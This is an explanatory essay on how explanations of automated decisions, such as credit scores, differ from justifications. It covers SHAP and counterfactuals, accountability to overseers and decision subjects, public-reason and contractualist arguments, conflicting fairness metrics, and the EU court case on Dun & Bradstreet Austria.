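# When explaining an AI system's decision justifies it to overseers, users and the people affected

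## Explaining, justifying and being held to account

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or a treatment. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote. Many are machine-learning models, which derive patterns from records of past cases and can be too complex for anyone to follow in full. Because of this opacity, European lawmakers included duties to explain in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, and in the AI Act of 2024. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for making the outputs of such models understandable.

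An explanation of a decision can be true, complete and well understood without justifying the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that its model rated her too likely to default, mainly because of her low income and two recent missed payments. She follows each step and disputes none of the facts, but she still thinks the refusal was wrong. The bank has not given her a reason to accept its way of deciding, and more detail about the calculation would not give her one.

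Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, base their account of automated decisions on the difference between explanation and justification. In their sense, an explanation describes the process that led to a decision, and it succeeds when the person who receives it understands. A justification gives reasons meant to establish that the decision is legitimate. More generally, an explanation is an account of how or why a system produced a decision, while a justification gives reasons to show that the decision, or the system behind it, is right or acceptable. A justification may or may not include an account of how the decision came about, according to a survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026).

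Every justification relies on a standard: the norm, goal or test of evidence by which a decision counts as good. The bank's standard might be "lend to those likely to repay". The applicant can argue that the bank misapplied it, perhaps because her file contains a mistake. She can also reject the standard itself, and then proof that the bank applied it correctly will not move her. (Whose standard should prevail in that case is a matter of long dispute.)

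### Good reasons and actual reasons

Philosophers draw a related distinction between reasons that favour an action and reasons that move someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of a British finance minister, the Chancellor, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it because it counts in the tax's favour whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is one the agent actually acted on. An honest Chancellor may introduce the tax because it will reduce obesity, in which case the two reasons coincide. A corrupt one may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A truthful explanation of her decision would mention the company, but a sound justification of the tax would rest on children's health, so the tax may be worth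 keeping even if she should lose her job.

The same entry separates both of these from reasons that merely explain. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, while the consideration that moves him is her supposed infidelity. Since she is innocent, it gives him no normative reason to kill her. Machine-learning models are a less clear case, because their outputs have causes but philosophers disagree about whether the usual explanation methods reveal reasons of any kind.

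Courts have long distinguished what produced a decision from what supports it. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) points out that judges are expected to set out the facts, the legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not a record of their firing neurons or wandering thoughts. Górski borrows two terms from the philosophy of science: the "context of discovery" is how someone reached a conclusion, and the "context of justification" is how they defend it. On this view, bank customers need a defence of the decision, whereas technical explanation methods mostly show how it was reached. But a litigant who learned that a judge had ruled out of prejudice and found respectable legal grounds afterwards would have a new grievance. What produced a decision therefore still matters, if only as a check on the reasons given for it later.

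### One credit score, explained in two ways

Tajouri and colleagues use a small example to show what the common methods produce. A bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and it refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The applicant has an income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model estimates a probability of 0.8, which is above the threshold.

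A feature attribution divides that number among the applicant's characteristics. The best-known version is SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Attributions of this additive type satisfy an exact condition, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) states as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is a baseline (typically the model's average output) and each further φ is the contribution of one feature. For the refused applicant the sum runs as follows.

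| Component | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low income | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two recent defaults | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stable job | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The contributions come from the Shapley value, a formula in game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In effect, the method adds the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three features), and averages how much each feature moves the expected output. If low income and past defaults raised the risk only in combination, the formula would split their joint effect equally between them. The figure of +0.3 therefore does not mean that an applicant with a clean record would have scored 0.3 lower. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raise a similar worry about all methods that give each feature a single weight, because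 a feature's effect can depend on the other features and on how much the feature changes.

Other methods fit a simple model to the complex one around a single case and report the simple model's weights. This approximation may not be a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the output.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, rather than the arithmetic behind it. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 100 euros a month higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it and obtain a different one in future. An algorithm typically searches for an altered version of the application that changes the output while staying as close as possible to the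 original. The search doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, but someone has to choose how to measure closeness, including whether another 100 euros a month is a smaller change than one default fewer. Huang and Grote (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. The person who selects one for the applicant therefore has considerable room to choose a convenient one.

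Neither method gives any reason to think the threshold is in the right place. Such a reason would have to take into account what the bank stands to gain and lose on a loan. Suppose the bank earns 1,000 euros if the customer repays and loses 1,000 if the customer defaults. If the probability of default is p, the bank's expected gain is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p, which is positive when p is below 0.5. If a default costs 4,000 euros instead, the break-even point drops to 0.2. Neither calculation includes the harm that a refusal does to an applicant who would have repaid. Whether the bank should count that harm is a question about its standard, which studying the model's outputs cannot answer.

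The choice of factors is open to the same challenge. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' constructed dialogues, the applicant replies that her defaults followed a short illness and that she has paid on time ever since, which raises the question of whether the old defaults should still weigh so heavily. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, traces such questions to a system's design. Her example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. People chose the training data, the features that represent Nora and the quantity that the algorithm optimises, and other choices could have produced another result. Telling Nora which features counted against her gives her no reason to trust the prediction. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise states that feature contributions do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification.

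Explanations are better at undermining a justification than at providing one. Huang and Grote consider a rejected job applicant who learns that, all else being equal, he would have got an interview if he had been white. This gives him strong grounds for demanding a review because law and morality already rule out race as a basis for hiring, and both sides are supposed to accept that standard. Where the standard is less obvious, the applicant needs further argument. Kyle Behm, a real applicant for low-skill service jobs, was rejected after a personality test. To claim discrimination, he also had to show that his bipolar disorder explained the test result and that it had little or no bearing on the work.

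Tajouri and colleagues also write out a possible justification from the bank. The bank would tell the applicant that its credit policy exists to keep people from taking on risks they cannot bear, that it sets the income threshold using statistical models and regulatory guidelines that balance access to credit with responsible lending, and that people near the threshold can get another product or a fresh assessment. This is the right kind of answer because it connects the refusal to a purpose she might share, but it is only a set of assertions. She can now ask whether the threshold protects borrowers or mainly protects the bank's margin, though the bank may not have to reply.

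### What accountability adds

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another, which can judge the answer and may impose consequences. The usual analysis comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which examined how European institutions answer for what they do. Bovens calls the party that owes the account the actor and the party that receives it the forum. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office.

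The process begins when the actor informs the forum about its conduct. Explanation belongs to this stage, though the forum will usually expect a justification too when something has gone wrong. The forum must then be able to question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. After that, it may pass judgement. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes much the same sequence, in which the duty to give reasons comes first and debate follows.

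Bovens adds that the actor must face possible consequences, because otherwise it is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen in many countries, obtain redress for people without any formal power to punish, and because a forum may approve of what it finds and reward the actor. Consequences can be indirect. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot enforce its recommendations, but a parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

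These conditions exclude much of what is called accountability. A bank that posts a technical description of its credit model on its website is being transparent, but no particular forum has examined the description, and no one has to answer questions about it. Asking customers for their views before launching the model is consultation rather than accountability, which in Bovens's sense requires actors to answer for what they have already done.

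Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the scheme to automated decisions. In his example, a customer who has been refused a loan demands a justification, and the bank explains how its system works and why it is appropriate for the purpose. The customer then accepts or rejects this explanation. If the customer rejects it, the bank might have to revise the decision, hand it to a human employee or face a sanction. Binns observes that people who call for accountability seldom discuss this last step, although most of the difficulty lies there. The bank might cite the past success of its machine-learning techniques, the scientific rigour behind its test or, more fancifully, divine providence. A customer could doubt any of these, and the structure of accountability does not by itself determine which doubts should count.

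What the bank must have kept on record depends on whether it has to explain a refusal or justify it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never on record. If the bank stored the score but not who set the threshold, or on what evidence, it can explain the refusal but can't justify it.

An honest explanation can also fail to justify a decision. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public employee who uses software to rank job candidates. Asked for her reasons, she answers truthfully that she had little time and that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate means available. Nobody trained her properly, so she does not know that the software is unreliable for this post. Her answer gives her motivating reason, but no reasonable person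 should be satisfied with it. Loi and Spielkamp think that blaming her would not achieve accountability, since her managers encouraged the practice and also owe an explanation.

### Overseers, users and decision subjects

The contents of a good account depend heavily on who asks for it. An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking a system or its operator, such as a regulator, court, auditor or outside evaluator. A user, such as a loan officer, works with the system's output. A decision subject is a person the system makes decisions about.

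Overseers need evidence about how the system treats everyone it affects. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a technical account, meant for developers, that would suit an auditor equally well. In it, a credit model scores 0.91 on a common measure of how well it ranks risky applicants above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it makes one type of error too often among people under 30 with low and stable incomes. A refused applicant could not find that out from her own file. Huang and Grote hold that justification should address whether the model as a whole is reliable and fair, and whether anyone should be using it. This is a system-level justification, which defends a whole decision system, including its goals, design choices and effects. Huang and Grote acknowledge that Dishaw disagrees, holding that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision.

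Users have a narrower, more practical need, which is to know whether to follow a particular recommendation and where the system tends to fail. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that simplified models can help trained professionals predict what a complex system will do, provided they know the range of cases in which the simplification holds. That condition is hard to meet. Górski reports studies in which lawyers read texts where an explanation method had marked the passages most relevant to the classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the markings.

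People subject to a decision ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. They need different information for each question. Advice on getting a better result, known as recourse, must concern things the person can change, such as income or work experience. Giving such advice also means assuming that the decision was proper. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know about features that should have played no part, which are often things she cannot change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual will serve both purposes.

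A person affected by a decision may also have a valid complaint even when the system is accurate overall. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan named Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so it makes sense to associate them with fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good reason to think that his case is among the other 5 per cent. The hospital's evidence of overall accuracy could fully satisfy a regulator without addressing his complaint.

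He could hardly check that evidence himself, and Huang and Grote do not think he should have to. In their view, experts should produce the proof that a system is reliable, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. Loi and Spielkamp call the corresponding arrangement indirect public accountability, in which auditors examine for the public what it cannot examine itself. They analysed 16 guideline documents on AI in public administration and found that the debate needed more clarity about what auditors are entitled to and what their audits are for. Until those points are settled, people who rely on an auditor's assurance have to trust a second institution.

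### When a justification succeeds

People who call a decision "justified" may be applying any of several tests. Correctness is, in one respect, the most demanding. A justification is correct if its factual claims are true, its standard is sound and the decision follows from them. Huang and Grote divide justification into an epistemic part, which concerns reliability, and a moral part, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. They suggest that the epistemic part comes first, because a model with unreliable outputs will almost inevitably treat people unfairly as well. The problem with using correctness as a test is that both sides in a dispute usually claim to be correct.

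A justification is reasonably acceptable if reasonable people could accept its reasons, whether or not the people addressed do. Binns takes this test from the idea of public reason in political philosophy, which requires those who hold power to justify it by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. He repeats an example from the philosopher David Estlund: even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, that would not entitle the state to coerce atheists on grounds of Catholic doctrine. The doctrine would be true, but the justification would still fail because atheists can reasonably reject its premises. The result then depends heavily on who counts as reasonable, and the bank and its customer may not agree on that either.

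Actual acceptance requires that the people addressed accept the reasons. It has the advantage of being observable, in surveys and in the number of appeals, but it is also the easiest of the three to obtain by deceit. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that screens out job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, which may well persuade people, but the address requirement in fact serves to exclude poorer candidates or those from ethnic minorities.

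Tajouri and colleagues switch between the last two tests. They call the bank's reply a justification because a reasonable person could accept it, even one who disagrees with the outcome, but elsewhere they tie success to winning the recipient's agreement. The refused applicant's case shows why the difference matters. She might accept the bank's assurance that the income threshold protects borrowers, and an auditor might later discover that the bank set it with only its own losses in mind. Or the auditor might confirm everything the bank told her, and she might still reject the bank's reply because she thinks the risk of borrowing was hers to take.

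## A refused loan: whose standard should prevail?

The applicant who thinks the risk of borrowing was hers to take is at an impasse with her bank, and more information about its model will not end it. Binns, who made this kind of impasse his main problem, argues that every automated decision system rests on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Some concern evidence, such as the assumption that other people's repayment records are a good guide to hers, and others are moral, such as the assumption that it is fair to judge her by those records at all. He mentions online lenders whose choice of data makes such disputes likely. They observed how fast applicants scrolled through the website and whether they used capital letters correctly on the form, because both correlated with creditworthiness.

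He would expect a serious account from the bank to state these assumptions openly. The bank would say where its data came from, defend its modelling assumptions, give its error rates, argue for its threshold and describe any steps it took against discrimination. The applicant might hear all this and still object, because the bank would be relying throughout on its own standards, which she does not share.

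If the bank's standard prevails, the bank justifies its decision whenever it finds its own reasons good. The applicant can ask questions, but nothing she says can count against the bank. Binns warns that accountability would then become a "ritualised compliance procedure" that gives the system superficial legitimacy. If the applicant's standard prevails, a person who distrusts all statistics could veto the most accurate and carefully tested score. Other applicants could veto it for different reasons. One might hold that only past repayment should count and another that an illness should wipe the record clean, and no lending rule could satisfy both. Binns objects to both arrangements because one party could impose standards that the other could not reasonably accept.

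### Public reason as a way out

Political philosophers have long worked on a larger version of this problem. Citizens who disagree about religion, morality and the good life must still live under common laws. If a law rests on beliefs that some citizens reasonably reject, those citizens are subject to the will of the others. Public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas revived, is meant to prevent this by justifying laws on grounds that all reasonable citizens can share. These grounds might include equal basic liberties, equality of opportunity and, on some accounts, widely accepted science. Binns applies the idea to both the evidential and the moral assumptions of an automated system. He expects the list of shared principles to emerge as citizens adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

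This rules out several things a bank might do. Binns describes a rental agency that trains a scoring model on the past choices of landlords, some of whom turned tenants away because of their religion. The landlords could not have defended those choices on shared grounds, so the agency cannot defend a model that copies them. A bank that trains its model on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers is in the same position. If a bank's only answer is that a neural network produced the refusal, it has offered no principle at all, and Binns thinks people may treat the justification as having failed by default. He would also have the bank set out its goals, and the limits on them, in advance, because a system that maximises one outcome without limits could breach many shared principles.

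The same restriction applies to people who complain. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of a certain religion and the agency removes that preference from its data. A tenant who benefited from it may now find housing harder to get, but on Binns's account he has no valid complaint, because not everyone could accept his religion as a reason to favour him.

The refused applicant has a stronger case. When she says that the risk of borrowing is hers to take, she appeals to individual liberty, which anyone would count as a shared principle. How well this answers the bank depends largely on which purpose the bank is prepared to defend for its income threshold. Her argument is good against the claim that the threshold protects borrowers, but poor against the claim that it protects the bank's own money, since a default costs the lender too.

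### Is a correlation enough?

People who agree about equality and liberty may still disagree about what makes a good basis for a prediction. Binns takes an example from a European Union court decision on insurance. Being a woman may correlate with responsible driving without causing it, and the real cause may be a psychological or social disposition that is more common among women. If only causes are legitimate grounds for treating people differently, an insurer should not set premiums by sex, no matter how well sex predicts accidents.

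Binns suggests that Rawls's category of plain truths, which citizens generally accept or can find out for themselves, may help here. Recent missed payments probably qualify as evidence, because anyone can see why a person who has just missed two instalments might miss a third. Misuse of capital letters probably does not qualify, even if the lender has solid figures. An applicant could reasonably suspect that the pattern reflects schooling, dyslexia or a different first language, and that the lender is penalising her for one of these.

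A strict demand for causes would go too far, though. A missed payment last year does not itself cause one next year, since low income may cause both. A lender that could use only proven causes would have to give up most credit scoring. Binns also notes the argument that prediction is enough where a decision requires nothing more, but leaves the question open. A bank can make that argument with some force because it mainly needs to know who will repay. If it appeals to public reason, it cannot rely on evidence that only its own specialists would accept, but reasonable people can still disagree about whether a well-tested correlation is enough.

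### Must the bank be able to explain its model?

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure drew a stronger conclusion from the same ideas. Citizens can judge whether the reasons for a decision are compatible with shared principles only if they can find out what those reasons were. Maclure therefore argued that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities, all of which a refused loan can affect.

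One objection is that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer cannot inspect her own brain, and she may come up with her reasons after deciding. Maclure replied that this comparison leaves out the institutions in which people make decisions. These institutions hear appeals and review past decisions, which makes up for much of what an individual cannot report. An opaque model has no such safeguards unless people build them.

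But if institutions can compensate for an opaque officer, they might also compensate for an opaque model. Maclure accepted that social and institutional answers to the problem are often more trustworthy than technical ones. A bank might then satisfy public reason with independent tests, published error rates and an appeal to a person who can overturn the score, even if nobody could trace the model's inner workings.

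Whether such measures are enough depends on the complaint. Independent tests could show that the bank has good reason to use this model on people like the applicant, but not whether a misread payslip had raised her own score. She can challenge that error only if someone, not necessarily the bank, is able to find it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions why the decision-maker must give the reasons when others can discover them by studying the wider environment behind a decision. An auditor who compared thousands of refusals might know better than the bank's staff why applicants from one district do badly. The auditor would still need the bank's records, so even on this view the bank would have to share them.

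### Two tests of what people could accept

Binns and Maclure both rely heavily on the idea of what reasonable people could accept. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Rainer Forst have tried to make this idea more precise.

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon counts an act as right if it accords with principles that no suitably motivated person "could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". His better-known 1998 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, similarly defines wrong acts as those that such principles would disallow. The agreement is hypothetical and concerns principles for regulating behaviour in general, so the applicant has to object to the principle behind her refusal, not just to the refusal itself, and compare that principle with the alternatives. For example, depositors and other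 borrowers could reasonably reject a rule that banks must lend to everyone, because they would bear the losses.

Scanlon's test does give her an argument against the way the bank set its threshold. The break-even point of 0.5, with 1,000 euros at stake either way, took no account of applicants who would have repaid. As Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of Scanlon's essays, welfare matters on this theory because a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave his well-being no weight. Suppose the harm of a mistaken refusal is worth 500 euros. Approving a loan is then better than refusing it when

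1,000 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p > −500 × (1 − p)

which is true when p, the probability of default, is below 0.6. The figure of 500 euros is invented, and Scanlon would not simply add up gains and losses across people as this sum does. Still, it gives an idea of what a successful objection to the bank's standard would achieve. The threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and some people would get loans that the bank used to refuse. The applicant in the earlier example, with an estimated risk of 0.8, would not be among them.

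*The Justification of Basic Rights* (Forst, 2017) argues that everyone subject to a set of norms has a basic right to justification, and that the reasons for basic norms must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that people may not make demands that they deny to others, or impose on others views, interests or values that cannot be generalised. Generality means that everyone to whom a norm applies must be equally involved in justifying it. A review of Forst's *The Right to Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that reciprocity stops anyone from claiming to speak for other people's "true" interests without mutual justification. This objection applies directly to a bank that restricts credit for the borrower's own good.

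The two accounts differ over whether anyone has to talk to the applicant. A conscientious bank could apply Scanlon's test without consulting anyone, by imagining the objections people might raise to its rule. Forst wants norms to be justifiable in principle and also to go through real procedures of justification. In his lead essay for *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), he argues that justice is fundamentally about how people are treated rather than what they have. He thinks a dictatorship that largely secured people's basic capabilities might be better in some ways than a destitute democracy, but not more just. A bank with an excellent model but nobody to hear objections resembles that dictatorship.

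Forst's strict conditions, however, apply only to basic rights and the framework of society, so they don't give the applicant a veto over every threshold. Lower-level norms need only come from institutions in which people can demand and offer reasons. A credit threshold is presumably a lower-level norm, so the applicant can claim a say, as a citizen, in the law on lending and a real opportunity to challenge the bank under that law. She doesn't need skill in argument to have this claim, because Forst extends the right to justification to people who cannot exercise it themselves. On that view, a bank owes a justification even to a customer who can't follow the statistics.

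### Two fair rules that conflict

These theories are easy to apply when the bank's or the applicant's standard is indefensible, but harder when both standards are good.

A hypothetical bank receives loan applications from two groups of 3,000 people each. In group A, 20 per cent would default if they got a loan, and in group B, 40 per cent would. In both groups, the bank refuses 70 per cent of the people who would default, and 60 per cent of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

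| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 1,200 |
| Would repay | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Defaulters refused | 420 | 840 |
| Good payers refused | 280 | 560 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good payers refused | 11.7% | 31.1% |

The bank can argue that it treats the groups alike because its refusals are equally well founded in each. An applicant from group B who would have repaid can object that the bank refuses good payers in her group more than two and a half times as often as good payers in group A.

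This gap is not a peculiarity of the example. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this setting a "positive" is a prediction of default, which leads to a refusal. The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
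- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the bank refuses.

The formula comes from counting people. Out of N applicants, p × N would default, and the bank refuses a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For every defaulter it refuses, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV good payers, which here is two for every three defaulters. Dividing the number of good payers refused by the total number of good payers, (1 − p) × N, gives the FPR. This is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.117, for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.311, for group B. If two groups have different default rates but the same PPV and FNR, the bank must refuse their good payers at different rates, unless it never refuses a good payer or never refuses a defaulter.

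The bank could equalise the rates for good payers by bringing group B's rate down to 11.7 per cent. To do that while still refusing 70 per cent of the group's defaulters, it would need a more accurate model, such that 80 per cent of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted. With the model it has, it could instead raise the threshold for group B alone. It would then approve more defaulters in that group and lend to its members at a level of risk at which it refuses people in group A. A refused applicant in group A would then have a complaint of her own. Better data about group B would narrow the conflict, though in practice only perfect prediction or equal default rates would remove it.

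The applicant can also dispute the numbers. Nobody can observe whether the people a bank refused would have repaid, so the bank has to estimate this, perhaps by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally turn down.

The best-known real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the score had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's data, about 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with that rating did reoffend.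 Recorded reoffending was more common among the black defendants, so a score that was about equally reliable for both groups could hardly have had equal error rates too. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center points to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's discussion of the case in a review of her paper *Algorithmic bias*. On this view, even people who aim only for accuracy have to decide whose accuracy matters and which errors they prefer.

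### Are shared principles too thin?

Public reason does not obviously settle this conflict. The bank and the applicant from group B both appeal to equal treatment, and neither relies on religious doctrine or bad statistics. Scanlon's test does not obviously settle it either, because good payers in group B have grounds to reject the bank's rule, and people in group A have grounds to reject a rule that refuses them at a lower level of risk. Adams (2001), discussing Scanlon's theory, asks whether there is any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject. The parties also disagree about whether refusing a good payer is a worse mistake than approving a defaulter. Settling the conflict by assuming that it is would go against Nagel's warning that Scanlon's method must not covertly appeal to the moral principles it is supposed to support.

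The economist Amartya Sen holds that several impartial principles can be valid at once, and gives the example of children who have different kinds of claim to the same flute. Forst objects that this leaves it unclear which principle should override the others. His own theory does not rank the two lending rules either, but it does say that people should choose between them through a procedure in which those affected take part as equals and can contest the result. That is probably the best reply to the charge of thinness. Public reason still limits the arguments anyone may use in making the choice. The bank may argue from the cost of each kind of error, or from the quality of its data about each group, but not from a wish to have fewer customers from group B.

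Some recent evidence suggests that ordinary people could take part in such a choice. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people evaluated 13 systems that inform government decisions. They worked through trade-offs between kinds of fairness and adjusted their evaluations to each system's context. The study examined how people reason, so it does not show that members of groups A and B would settle on one rule. Johnson's own proposal requires less agreement. She expects no universal set of standards, so she would have organisations be open about the ones they choose and consider ethical oversight like that of the boards that review research on human subjects.

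### Who counts as reasonable?

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, argues against Binns that the shared principles are not neutral. In her view, public reason works only among people who already accept values such as freedom of conscience, toleration and equality, and a society can agree on a discriminatory norm. Her example is a social media post declaring that Allah is the only god and that all others are false. A moderation system might treat the post as one believer's opinion or as an attack on liberal values, and later generations may see removing the post as discrimination.

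Lending has a history of such norms. Until 1974, American lenders could generally refuse credit to a married woman unless her husband signed, and many people at the time thought that reasonable. Benton would keep public reason but have societies audit their shared norms from one generation to the next. She concedes that how to do this needs further explanation.

Defenders of public reason can answer that they promised only terms that free and equal people could accept, not neutrality between all values. The signature rule fails that test, however popular it was, because it did not treat wives as equals. This answer is right about the theory, but it gives little help to people who live under such a norm and sincerely believe it passes, and they are the ones who would benefit from an audit.

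Benton also observes that religious fundamentalists in a liberal society cannot publicly justify their doctrines, which therefore count as unreasonable. If a bank similarly treated acceptance of credit scoring as part of being reasonable, no reasonable applicant could ever reject a credit score. The best defence is to define reasonableness by how people treat one another, whatever they conclude. If an applicant says that lenders should never judge people by the behaviour of others, she is reasonable on Forst's condition of reciprocity if she would accept the same rule for everyone, even when it raised the interest she pays. The bank then owes her an answer, which it would not owe an applicant who wanted an exemption only for herself.

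Someone still has to decide whether a given objection meets the condition. If the bank decides, the rubber stamp returns. (The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects more generally that public reason leaves citizens passive.)

### Does a private bank owe this much?

A bank may accept that all this applies to governments but deny that it applies to businesses. A private person can refuse to lend to a neighbour without giving reasons, and the bank may think it has the same freedom. Binns agrees that governments may rightly face stricter standards than companies, but he thinks companies too must often justify their actions by publicly acceptable principles. Some private choices are exempt altogether. Hardly anyone complains, for example, that dating services match people by gender and sexuality.

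Lazar holds that, with rare exceptions, the powerful exercise power legitimately only if they can explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf, or by whose licence, they act. A bank does not act on behalf of an applicant it refuses, but it usually needs a public licence to operate. One could therefore argue, stretching Lazar's phrase a little, that the bank owes the public an explanation of its lending even if it owes the applicant none.

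The case for a duty to the applicant herself gets stronger as she has fewer alternatives. If a dozen lenders all buy the same credit score, a low score shuts her out of the whole market, which gives the company that produces it more power over her than a neighbour who is reluctant to lend her money.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) treats the duty to justify as a matter of degree. Nobody could sensibly expect a justification for each prediction in high-speed financial trading. A person might claim one as a right when a decision distributes scarce resources such as medical care or government contracts. For decisions in between, an institution could provide a justification on application, much as a higher court reviews a case only when someone appeals. An ordinary loan seems to belong in this middle group, and European law takes a broadly similar approach to loans, already obliging companies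 to explain some automated credit decisions. This does little for an applicant who doesn't know that a score decided her case, because she has no reason to ask for a justification.

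## A refused telephone contract: what European law requires a company to explain

A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit checks. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what a company must tell a person about an automated decision.

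CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could understand from this how the company had predicted her behaviour. The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied, even though the company had disclosed nothing new since the judgment.

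CK then took the city's refusal to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. According to the expert, this included the data about her used in the score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's explanation against them.

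The information the company had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had rated her too poor a risk for a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The company seemed to have explained a score that had not decided her case. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to disclose, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if the material contained trade secrets or other people's data.

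### The provisions CK relied on

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to learn whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her. If it does, she can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Because the article does not list the grounds for contesting a decision, she may challenge the standard the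 organisation applied as well as its calculations, but the article does not oblige the organisation to reconsider that standard.

CK's complaint was against the credit agency, although the operator had turned her away. An earlier ruling, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, explains why she could bring it. In that 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a score automatically already falls under Article 22 if the business that receives the score relies on it heavily in deciding whether to deal with the person. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe the judgment in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry.

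### What the Court required

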